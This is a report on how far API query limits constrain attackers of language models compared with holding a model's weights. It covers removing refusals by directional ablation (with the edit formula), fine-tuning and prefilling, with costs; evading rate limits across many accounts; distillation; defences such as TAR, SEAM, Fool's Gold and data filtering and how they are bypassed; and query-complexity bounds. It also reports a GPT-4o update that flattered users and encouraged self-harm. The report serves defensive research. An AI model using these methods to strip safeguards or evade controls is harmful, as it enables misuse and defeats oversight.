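# How far query limits constrain attackers compared with holding a model's weights

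## What an attacker can do with queries and what with weights

Developers distribute large language models in two main ways. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text and get text back. Or it can publish the model for download, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. With an API, the company can count, filter and record every query (an input and its response). How much protection this gives depends on what an attacker could do with a copy of the model instead.

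That copy consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that make up a trained model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary, then picks a token and repeats the process. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much some chosen quantity would rise or fall if each weight, or each part of the input, changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a small set of new examples. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the model to comply with them.

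People can get a model's weights through release, leak or theft. OpenAI sells access to its strongest models but has released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put that model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. In a leak, someone with legitimate access passes on a copy. A thief has to get the weights out of a data centre, and in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) expect the incentive for theft to grow as models become more powerful and more costly to develop.

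Breaking into a hosted service gives an attacker less than stealing the model's weights. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access, through an outside vendor's systems, to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to about 40 companies. Such access lets an intruder send queries but does not give them the weights, and the company can still revoke it.

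### Levels of access

There are several degrees of access between an ordinary chat and a full copy of a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts them for outside testers, but the scale applies equally well to attackers. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals or the ability to fine-tune on one's own data, and white-box access opens up everything.

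An attacker with the least access sees only the model's text output. They can try an input, read the answer and adjust. This is enough to search for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. But sampling cannot cover the space of possible inputs, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and a refusal doesn't show how close the input came to working. Text output also helps an attacker copy the model, since every answer can become a training example for another model.

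Some providers also return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that gives the logarithm of each output token's probability, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. Someone who sees only text needs roughly 10,000 samples to measure a 1% probability to within about a tenth of its value. If the token is among those returned, a single query supplies the number. The attacker can then tell whether a reworded prompt made refusal slightly less likely. A log-probability is also the token's logit minus a constant shared by every token at that position, and Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can use such values to work out a model's internal dimensions.

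Hosts differ in how much of this information they return. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) describes withholding raw logits as a protection against model theft, and *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that providers limit the list of top tokens to different lengths. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

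Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider decides whether customers see it. Visible reasoning helps someone attacking the safeguards tell whether the model refused or did not know the answer, and so whether to keep trying. It is probably more useful to someone copying the model, because a worked solution teaches another model more than an answer alone. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that security researchers at Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move reasoning traces between models. That could lower the cost of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning as black-box access and rank it below log-probabilities because it is still only text, though someone copying a model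 might well rank it higher.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model and keeps the weights. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which no prompt can do, but the provider can screen the examples and withdraw the resulting model. This option is becoming less available. From January 6, 2027, even OpenAI's active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs, according to its *Deprecations* page.

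An attacker who holds the full weights can read every logit and internal activation, compute any gradient, and train the model towards any objective. The filters that a company places around a hosted model are separate programs, so the attacker doesn't have to run them. Refusals trained into the weights are only a little harder to remove. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found at least one highly effective way to remove them from each of the 21 open-weight models they tested.

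An attacker who holds the weights still needs hardware and usually lacks the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced actors. This limit is real but weakens after the first success because, as they also note, one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the result to many others, who then need the hardware but not the skill.

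### The provider's controls

Price is the simplest control on a hosted model. Providers charge by the token, so the bill grows with the volume of text, regardless of content. A rate limit caps requests or tokens per minute and rejects the excess, which delays a patient attacker without reducing what they can eventually collect. A quota caps the total an account can use in a period, and providers often set it as a monthly spending limit.

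Under the limits on Anthropic's *Rate limits* page, a small account would reach its monthly spending cap long before the per-minute limits mattered much over a month. The standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2 range from 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute to 13,000 requests and 800,000 tokens, and the monthly spending caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000. An account constantly running at the lowest token limit would produce about 4.3 billion tokens in 30 days. To stay under $500, those tokens would have to cost less than 12 cents per million, but frontier models cost dollars per million. In the top standard tier, an account running constantly at the token limit would just reach its spending cap if output tokens cost about $6 per million, leaving aside the charge for input.

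These limits mostly rise over time. New organisations may start below them, but Anthropic raises the starting limits as an account builds up a history, and customers on custom terms have no monthly spending cap. OpenAI promotes an organisation to a higher tier automatically once its total credit purchases pass a threshold. An attacker who pays promptly while copying a model therefore looks much like a growing business. Rate limits exist largely to share out capacity. OpenAI also lists preventing abuse as a reason, but its example is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, not a customer using the answers to copy the model.

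The remaining controls check what users send and receive, how they behave, and who they are. A classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the response or both, and blocks what looks harmful. It lowers the chance that any one harmful query yields a useful answer, and it can flag the query on the user's account. The attacker normally sees that something was blocked but not the classifier's score. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the classifier's responses as grey-box access, partly because knowing its weak points would help someone evade it.

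A single query may look innocent, but reviewers may find the same request in a hundred wordings in a month of logs. Review makes detection more likely, though sometimes only after the model has answered. Bans shorten the life of an account, while identity checks limit how many accounts one person can open and raise the cost of replacing a lost one.

Most of these controls apply to accounts, which don't correspond one-to-one with people. OpenAI and Anthropic both set their limits by organisation. A company that has built an app on the API may have thousands of users behind one account, and OpenAI advises such developers to cap individual users themselves and consider reviewing the heaviest users manually. One attacker can also hold many accounts, which matters more here. The important number for the attacker is the query budget, the total number of queries they can make across all accounts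 before they stop or the provider stops them. It is roughly the number of accounts, times the queries each can make in a day, times the number of days each lasts.

Suppose an account allows 1,000 queries a day and lasts ten days before a ban. One account then yields 10,000 queries, and fifty yield 500,000. If the provider halves the daily limit, the attacker can restore the budget by opening fifty more accounts. Unlike a tighter rate limit, identity checks make those extra accounts expensive, and faster detection gets them banned sooner.

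*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons for counting queries to the target separately from the computation an attacker runs on their own hardware. Every black-box attack has to query the target, and quotas and abuse detection limit those queries. Outsiders can also count queries exactly, whereas they can only guess at the computation inside a closed model. The paper counts each generated response as one query, even when the attacker requests many in a single batch, so batching does not lower an attack's query count.

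### Two goals, five costs

An attacker may want to remove a model's safeguards so that it helps with something it should refuse. Another aim is to copy the model's capabilities and have a model that does similar work without the provider. Copying includes both distillation and model extraction, which recovers a model's parameters or exact behaviour from its answers.

A control on queries can hinder distillation but barely affect attempts to remove safeguards, or the reverse. Removing safeguards may take only one good answer, but the request is suspicious by nature. Distillation takes a great many answers, most of which can be about ordinary subjects such as algebra or programming. Price and quotas therefore hinder someone copying the model but hardly affect someone who wants a single answer. A classifier trained to spot questions about weapons hinders the person seeking that answer but lets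 the copier's algebra questions through. Reviewers can also detect copiers from logs, but they have to look for volume and repetition rather than dangerous content. Bans and identity checks can hinder both kinds of attacker, provided that something has already raised suspicion.

An attacker who holds the weights has already met the second goal, because they have the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation would produce. They only have the safeguards left to deal with.

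Such different attacks can be compared on five measures: queries, money, time, skill and the chance of detection. Attackers can often reduce one by increasing another. Using more accounts costs money but saves time, while working more slowly takes longer but may keep an account from reviewers' notice. Using a published method reduces the skill needed. An attacker who has the weights needs no queries to the provider and spends money on hardware instead of access. The chance of detection then depends on how the attacker got the weights, since a thief could be caught taking them but someone who downloads a public release runs no such risk.

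### Working offline, and with no way back

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can still do after launch: monitor use, limit query rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The difference is clearest when attacks fail. Each failed attack on a hosted model can leave a record, so the provider may learn of a technique before it works. An attacker who has the weights can fail any number of times without the developer knowing.

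Other people may notice some of this work because it happens in public. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. But people can learn little from a published version about who uses it or for what.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because its weights are public. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. The company can publish a corrected version, but users must choose to install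 it, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and the released model may be nearly as capable as the developer's best. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons risk, in OpenAI's own tests before the August 2025 release.

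An attacker with only query access can also end up with weights by distilling the hosted model into a copy. The copy will probably be weaker, but the attacker can run it offline indefinitely. Banning the accounts involved doesn't let the provider take the copy back, so its controls against copying have to work while the attacker is still sending queries.

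## Removing safeguards from downloaded weights

A chat model acquires most of its knowledge, including chemistry and programming, during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then add refusals through fine-tuning, which uses far less data and leaves most of the earlier learning intact. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain that information, and an attacker who holds the weights only has to remove the refusal.

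Refusal training is also shallow in that safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, according to earlier research cited in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026). If a response opens with agreement, the model tends to keep complying. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can write that opening themselves, which is known as prefilling.

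### Cutting out one direction

The known attack on weights that uses the least compute requires no training. As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared these arrows for harmful and harmless prompts in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They took the average difference between the two groups as a direction, and the models largely stopped refusing when they removed the part of each arrow that lay along it.

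Call that direction r, and scale it to length 1. The attack replaces each weight matrix W that adds to the list:

W becomes W − r rᵀW

For an input x, the original matrix contributes Wx, whose component along r is rᵀWx. The edited matrix contributes Wx − r(rᵀWx), which has no component along r. Multiplying it by rᵀ confirms this, giving rᵀWx − (rᵀr)(rᵀWx), which equals zero because rᵀr = 1. For example, in two dimensions with r = (0.6, 0.8), a contribution of (5, 0) has a component of 3 along r. Subtracting 3r leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to r.

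Once every such matrix has this form, the model can no longer write anything in the refusal direction, r. Contributions perpendicular to r pass through unchanged, which helps explain why the model keeps its other abilities. Researchers call the method directional ablation, though hobbyists know it as abliteration. Estimating r takes a few hundred example prompts. The edited model runs as fast as the original, and its owner can copy it freely.

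Treating refusal as a single direction is an approximation. Later research found that refusal involves several directions, some specific to certain subjects. Removing one usually disables most refusals, but not all.

### The price of an edited model

In 2023, attackers could already remove a model's refusals cheaply by fine-tuning it. Shi and colleagues describe three results from that period. One team removed refusals from open models with a hundred harmful examples and an hour on a GPU. Another spent under $200 to cut a 70-billion-parameter chat model's refusal rate to roughly 1%. A third needed only ten examples and did not hold the weights, since it used a provider's fine-tuning service.

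Open models have since grown and changed in design, and either change might have made refusals harder to remove. Shi and colleagues tested this on GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 288 small networks each, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Directional ablation still worked, lowering the refusal rate by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests. The original model refused between 51% and 100% of the requests in each set, and the edited model refused between 8% and 48%. Of 799 prompts with a clear verdict on both models, 546 went from refused to not refused and two went the other way. Removing a random direction instead changed almost nothing, so the effect did not come from general damage to the model.

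The researchers detected no loss of ability on four standard tests. But the samples were small, and the result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is compatible with a drop of 3.7 points. The edited model also stopped refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original had refused six out of 250.

On one benchmark, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate. Shi and colleagues then looked for directions specific to these three categories and removed up to twelve at once, but at least a fifth of the refusals always remained. These refusals are limited reassurance for developers, because on another benchmark the edited model refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and about 16% of 19 requests about chemical and biological harm, the subjects where a capable model could plausibly contribute to a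 disaster.

The new design did raise the skill required. Common abliteration tools are built for an older architecture, and on this model they would have missed more than 99% of the relevant matrices. Editing only the matrices they reach cut refusals by under 7 points, compared with 78 for the full edit, yet the tools would have reported success. Someone who can run a published script but not debug it would have failed. But Shi and colleagues' company had already published its edited model, so nobody else has to repeat the work. The researchers withheld their code because it would also work on other models.

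In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 open models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They work for a security company that wanted a model for authorised hacking, so they tried to remove only refusals about cybersecurity. They partly succeeded with Kimi K2, the largest model. On their own test set, its refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while it still refused 75% of requests about violence. On public benchmarks, its cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%. They noticed that edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to derive the edit, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results. The 7% may also be too low, because they identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that Shi and colleagues found misses politely worded refusals.

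Size did not predict how well a model resisted the procedure, which lowered refusals by 39 points in Qwen3-8B, by about one point in the larger Qwen3-14B, and not at all in Mistral Large. But Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other public tools can remove refusals from the resistant models, though they do so on every subject. That matters to a company that wants a selective edit, but most attackers would not mind.

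The whole study used about 600 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or 25 per model on average. Rental prices vary by supplier and contract, but $4 an hour is a reasonable assumption for this kind of chip. At that rate, computing cost about $2,400 for the whole study and $100 for the average model. The average would be $50 at $2 an hour and $250 at $10. The models differed greatly in size, but even if Kimi K2 had used a quarter of the GPU-hours, its share would have cost $600 at $4 an hour. These figures exclude the engineers' time but include repeated edits at six strengths and thousands of test answers, which an attacker could mostly skip.

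Using a large edited model costs more than making it. Shi and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs eight H100 chips, a few hundred harmful prompts and roughly five minutes to write the new weights to disk. Renting eight chips at $4 an hour each costs $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for a month of continuous use.

An edited model isn't necessarily useful, either. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) tested small models on defensive security tasks such as repairing vulnerable code. Removing the refusal direction raised the average score only from 0.46 to 0.50, while compliance with requests outside the permitted scope rose from 10% to 47%. Fine-tuning on a few hundred relevant examples raised the score to 0.87. Removing refusals gives an attacker access to the capabilities a model already has, and these models had few. The same edit to a model close to the frontier would release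 far more.

### Training refusals to withstand tampering

A developer who plans to release weights has to build in any protection beforehand. One approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. A well-known method called TAR simulates attacks during training. It fine-tunes temporary copies of the model on harmful examples, measures how readily they comply with harmful requests, and adjusts the original to try to reduce average compliance across many such attacks. The training objective also includes a term to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

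SEAM, a newer method, is designed to make the attack backfire. The model is trained so that the gradient for harmful tasks points in the opposite direction to the gradient for useful ones. Fine-tuning the model to be more harmful should then make it worse at everything.

According to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the best ones last several hundred. A step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples. A defence trained against certain attacks may fail against slightly different ones.

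Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to measure how well models' safeguards withstand tampering. They ran nine attacks on each of 21 models, five of which had extra defences, and searched through 40 settings for each combination. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, since a model too damaged to help anyone poses little danger. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. The most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74.

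The strongest attack was usually fine-tuning on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak, which averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an attacker gains little from the more sophisticated attack. Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger ones were no more resistant in preliminary tests. Fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

TAR was among the few defences that made a visible difference. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three base models. Four of these defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models.

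Some defences held against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and a training set with 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two tuned defences kept any model's score below 0.82. Someone who has the weights can always choose the full attack. A provider that runs fine-tuning for its customers can cap the number of steps and inspect the data, so a defence that doesn't protect publicly released weights might still be worth using there.

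The results so far mostly test defences against the type of attack they were designed for. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead tried ablation and prefilling, neither of which involves fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered before and after ablation, on three sets of requests.

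| Protection | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR held up better, though it had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%. Prefilling alone did much less than ablation, typically adding less than ten points.

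These success rates favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. A single version of SEAM picked at random answered almost no requests. But ten versions chosen by testing them on separate prompts achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. Someone working offline could use ten versions with little extra trouble.

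Kuo and colleagues then added simulated ablation to the training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a 1-billion-parameter model, this cut ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%. When they combined it with TAR on the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and ablation on 67%. Developers can keep adding simulated attacks to the training, but the knowledge remains in the model, and an attacker needs only one attack that they left out to recover it.

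### Spoiling the answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't depend on keeping a model's refusals intact. The released model behaves normally, but if an attacker removes its refusals by ablation, it answers fluently and gets something important wrong, so the attacker can't trust it.

The training simulates ablation on the model and rewards answers in which one critical element, such as a quantity or a temperature, is false. Other parts of the training keep the unedited model close to its original behaviour. Russinovich first tested the principle with a harmless marker phrase. The trained model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its responses before ablation and 99.98% afterwards.

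Russinovich tested the full method on eight models with requests about chemical and biological hazards. An AI judge checked the answers for flaws that would make a procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. In seven of the models, between 51% and 90% of the answers after ablation had such a flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of attack. In the eighth model, the smallest, only 20% did. Further attempts to train the defence away by rewarding compliance still left more than half of the answers flawed in the one model tested, because confident false answers look compliant.

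One way an attacker can get around the defence is to ask repeatedly and keep the details that recur. With 64 answers per request, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of the requests put to one model and 63% for another. Another way is to fine-tune the edited model on answers from elsewhere. Russinovich used a hundred unchecked answers from another company's uncensored model to repair a defended model, which reduced the share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The repaired model still stated fewer correct details than an undefended one would have.

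The defence also depends on keeping the original model's weights secret. It cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public, because an attacker can use those instead of the defended version.

The most serious gap in the defence is probably that it does not cover ordinary jailbreaks. It is designed to produce false answers after someone changes the weights, not when someone tricks the unedited model with a prompt. On one defended model, a set of jailbreak prompts cut the refusal rate to 1.7%, and the answers were about as accurate as the original model's. An attacker who knows about the defence can leave the weights alone and search for jailbreaks offline, with no limit on attempts.

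False instructions have risks of their own. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers potentially made the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who innocently download a modified version could also receive confident falsehoods. The method suits biology better than malicious code, because a wrong step in a biological procedure might waste months, while an attacker can often test code by running it.

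### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training, TAR and Fool's Gold all leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Another option is to keep it out by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats.

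Their filter had two stages. The first checked every document against a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen", and let through the roughly 90% that contained too few of them to be flagged. A small classifier then judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining set. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to the removed material.

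O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of biological threats using multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless topics. Choosing the longest answer every time would have scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

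The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood. By the end they had learned some of the subject, but far less than the attack would have recovered from a model whose knowledge was only suppressed.

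O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous text. It suppressed the biological knowledge about as well as filtering did. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge of biological threats, although the articles had not been chosen to teach it, while the filtered model recovered none. An attacker can therefore restore suppressed knowledge with almost any further training, but has to teach a filtered model the material it never learned.

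Russinovich's repair experiment supports the same conclusion. When the hundred borrowed answers were deliberately false, the same fine-tuning repaired nothing. The attacker gets only what the new material contains, and so needs a source for that material.

That source is likely to cost more than the computing. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which comes to $136 at $4 per GPU-hour. An attacker who can pay for 100 training steps can usually pay for 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data is the real obstacle. The team that produced the test and the papers used in the attack reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations, which also covered other subjects. Truly dangerous material would be harder to collect and would take expertise to recognise. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not test how much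 material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. An attacker might also get the data from another open model whose developer did not filter, or simply use that model.

Filtering looks much weaker in a study of smaller models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then measured how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

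The difference from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* probably comes mostly from how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about particular facts. An attacker needs the facts, so the question-based test is more relevant. Still, given this difference, no token count should be treated as the fixed amount needed to recover a capability.

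Glarou and Jaggi's main result is that developers can strengthen filtering by suppressing the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Recovering the knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, starting at three times as many tokens in the smallest model. Suppressing the same knowledge in the filtered model after pretraining increased the number of tokens needed by a factor of only 1.5. But 2 million tokens is a small amount of text, and one GPU could process it in minutes. Suppression also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, which overlaps with medicine.

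A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An attacker could therefore connect the model to a search engine or a folder of papers. Adding circuit breaking to filtering blocked this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right documents could also read them without a model, so the model adds less. A model might still help a novice understand them.

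Filtering training data does not make a model less willing to do harm. Other teams have removed toxic text and sometimes found that their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no such facts to insult people or comply with bad requests. By the same reasoning, filtering should work better against biological weapons than against hacking. A developer can discard virology papers and still sell a good programming assistant, but much of what makes a model useful to a hacker is ordinary coding skill.

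It is also unclear how well filtering works in the largest models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and finds that it becomes more effective as models grow. The paper warns that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. These filtering experiments stop at about 7 billion parameters, while the GLM model from which Shi and colleagues removed most refusals is more than 40 times as large.

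## What has been proved about the number of queries an attack needs

Unlike someone who holds the weights, an attacker on a hosted model must use a query for every test, so a provider setting limits would want to know how few queries an attack can take. Experiments cannot settle this, because if the best published attack takes 1,000 queries, a better one might take 50. A lower bound is a proof that no attacker can reach a stated goal with fewer than a certain number of queries. The goal's query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can reach it.

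Most of the proofs concern systems far simpler than a language model, and a prominent bound for language models is wrong as stated.

### One scale from black box to white box

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, studied classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into classes. Attackers can often make a classifier err by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker with the weights (white-box access) can calculate such a change, while one who can only query the classifier (black-box access) has to search for it. Each query reveals a little more about the classifier, and unlimited queries would reveal its response to every input, which for this purpose is as good as having the weights. Black-box and white-box access are therefore two ends of one scale, measured in queries.

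Their definition of query complexity compares an attacker limited to queries with one who has full knowledge of the classifier. Suppose both may move each input by at most a fixed distance, and the attacker with full knowledge could cause errors on, say, 40% of inputs. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker, after at most q yes-or-no queries, can cause errors on at least half that share, here 20%. The attacker must manage this for at least 99% of the classifiers that training might have produced.

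This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training algorithm, the kind of data and the correct labels. The only things they don't know are the specific training examples and any random choices made during training. After the last query, they must commit to a rule for changing inputs without testing it further. Głuch and Urbanke modelled this on real attacks in which someone trains an imitation on the target's answers, then uses the imitation to work out the attack.

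The definition depends on the attacker not having all the training examples. If the training algorithm were deterministic, an attacker who knew it and had every example could retrain the same classifier and so have white-box access without making any queries.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines query complexity differently, by how the number of queries grows with the number of inputs under attack. Głuch and Urbanke point out that this definition also requires the attacker to find every error that exists. Causing half the damage is easier, so a proof that even this takes many queries is more useful to a defender.

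### Counting the attacks that q answers can select

The main bound comes from a counting argument. An attacker's first query is fixed in advance, and each later query depends on the earlier answers. With yes-or-no answers, q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final attack. Any strategy can therefore end in at most 2^q different attacks.

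Let p be the chance that the best fixed attack, chosen without any queries, works on a randomly trained model. Each attack on the list works on at most a share p of the possible models, so the whole list covers at most 2^q × p of them. If κ is the permitted failure rate, the list has to cover at least 1 − κ:

2^q × p ≥ 1 − κ, and therefore q ≥ log2((1 − κ)/p)

Suppose p is 2^−20, or about one in a million, and κ is 0.01. The formula gives 19.99, so the attacker needs at least 20 queries. With ten queries, the attacker could choose among only 1,024 attacks and would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

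Głuch and Urbanke prove the bound using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The more the possible trained models differ in where they make mistakes, the less likely any one attack is to work on all of them, and the more queries an attacker needs. Their rule of thumb is that a classifier is safer if the boundary between its classes has higher entropy.

The guaranteed minimum number of queries is small because it grows only logarithmically as p, the best fixed attack's chance of success, shrinks. Making that attack a thousand times less likely to succeed adds only about ten queries to the minimum. To guarantee 10,000 queries, p would have to be around 2^−10,000.

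The argument also depends on short answers. If each query can return any of A different answers, 2^q becomes A^q and the minimum shrinks by a factor of log2 A. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can in principle return 100,000^100 different answers of 100 tokens, or 1,661 bits, so the minimum falls from 20 queries to one. Real answers give an attacker far less information than that, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but counting possible answers is not enough to work out how much less.

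A high value of p also makes the bound useless. Suppose a jailbreak developed on an open model works on half of all comparable hosted models. Then p is at least 0.5, and the bound shows at most that an attack needs one query.

### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

Getting a number from the formula requires calculating p for a particular kind of classifier. Głuch and Urbanke did this first for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new point the class of the closest training example. Their data lie on two parallel lines of length m, one for each class, with about 2m training examples scattered at random along them. Errors occur beside wide gaps between examples. If an attacker nudges a point there towards the other line, the closest example may belong to the wrong class.

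The gaps fall independently along the lines, so finding one doesn't help the attacker locate the others. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attacker needs at least some constant times m queries. In this proof, the attacker has to reach a share of the full damage that depends on the distance between the lines, instead of exactly half.

A classifier that separates the same data with one straight line is much easier to attack. Two binary searches find two points on the line, which are enough to determine it. The number of queries therefore does not depend on the size of the training set.

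The order-m result also concerns attacks that cause errors everywhere. An attacker who needs only one error can test one place after another until they find a wide gap, and the expected number of tries does not grow with m. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that attacking a single chosen input is a separate question, which is arguably more relevant to jailbreaks, where the attacker may want only one good answer.

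Their second example is a quadratic network, a small neural network that squares the signals in its one hidden layer. It learns an ellipsoidal boundary to separate points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. In an earlier experiment with d = 500, such a network misclassified an estimated one input in 10^20, yet small changes could cause errors on half of all inputs.

For this network, Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries. They prove this only for a simplified case, in which the errors fill a single cap of the sphere facing a random direction, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect on the order of d² queries to be enough. For d = 500, ignoring the unknown constants, the number of queries needed would be between 500 and 250,000.

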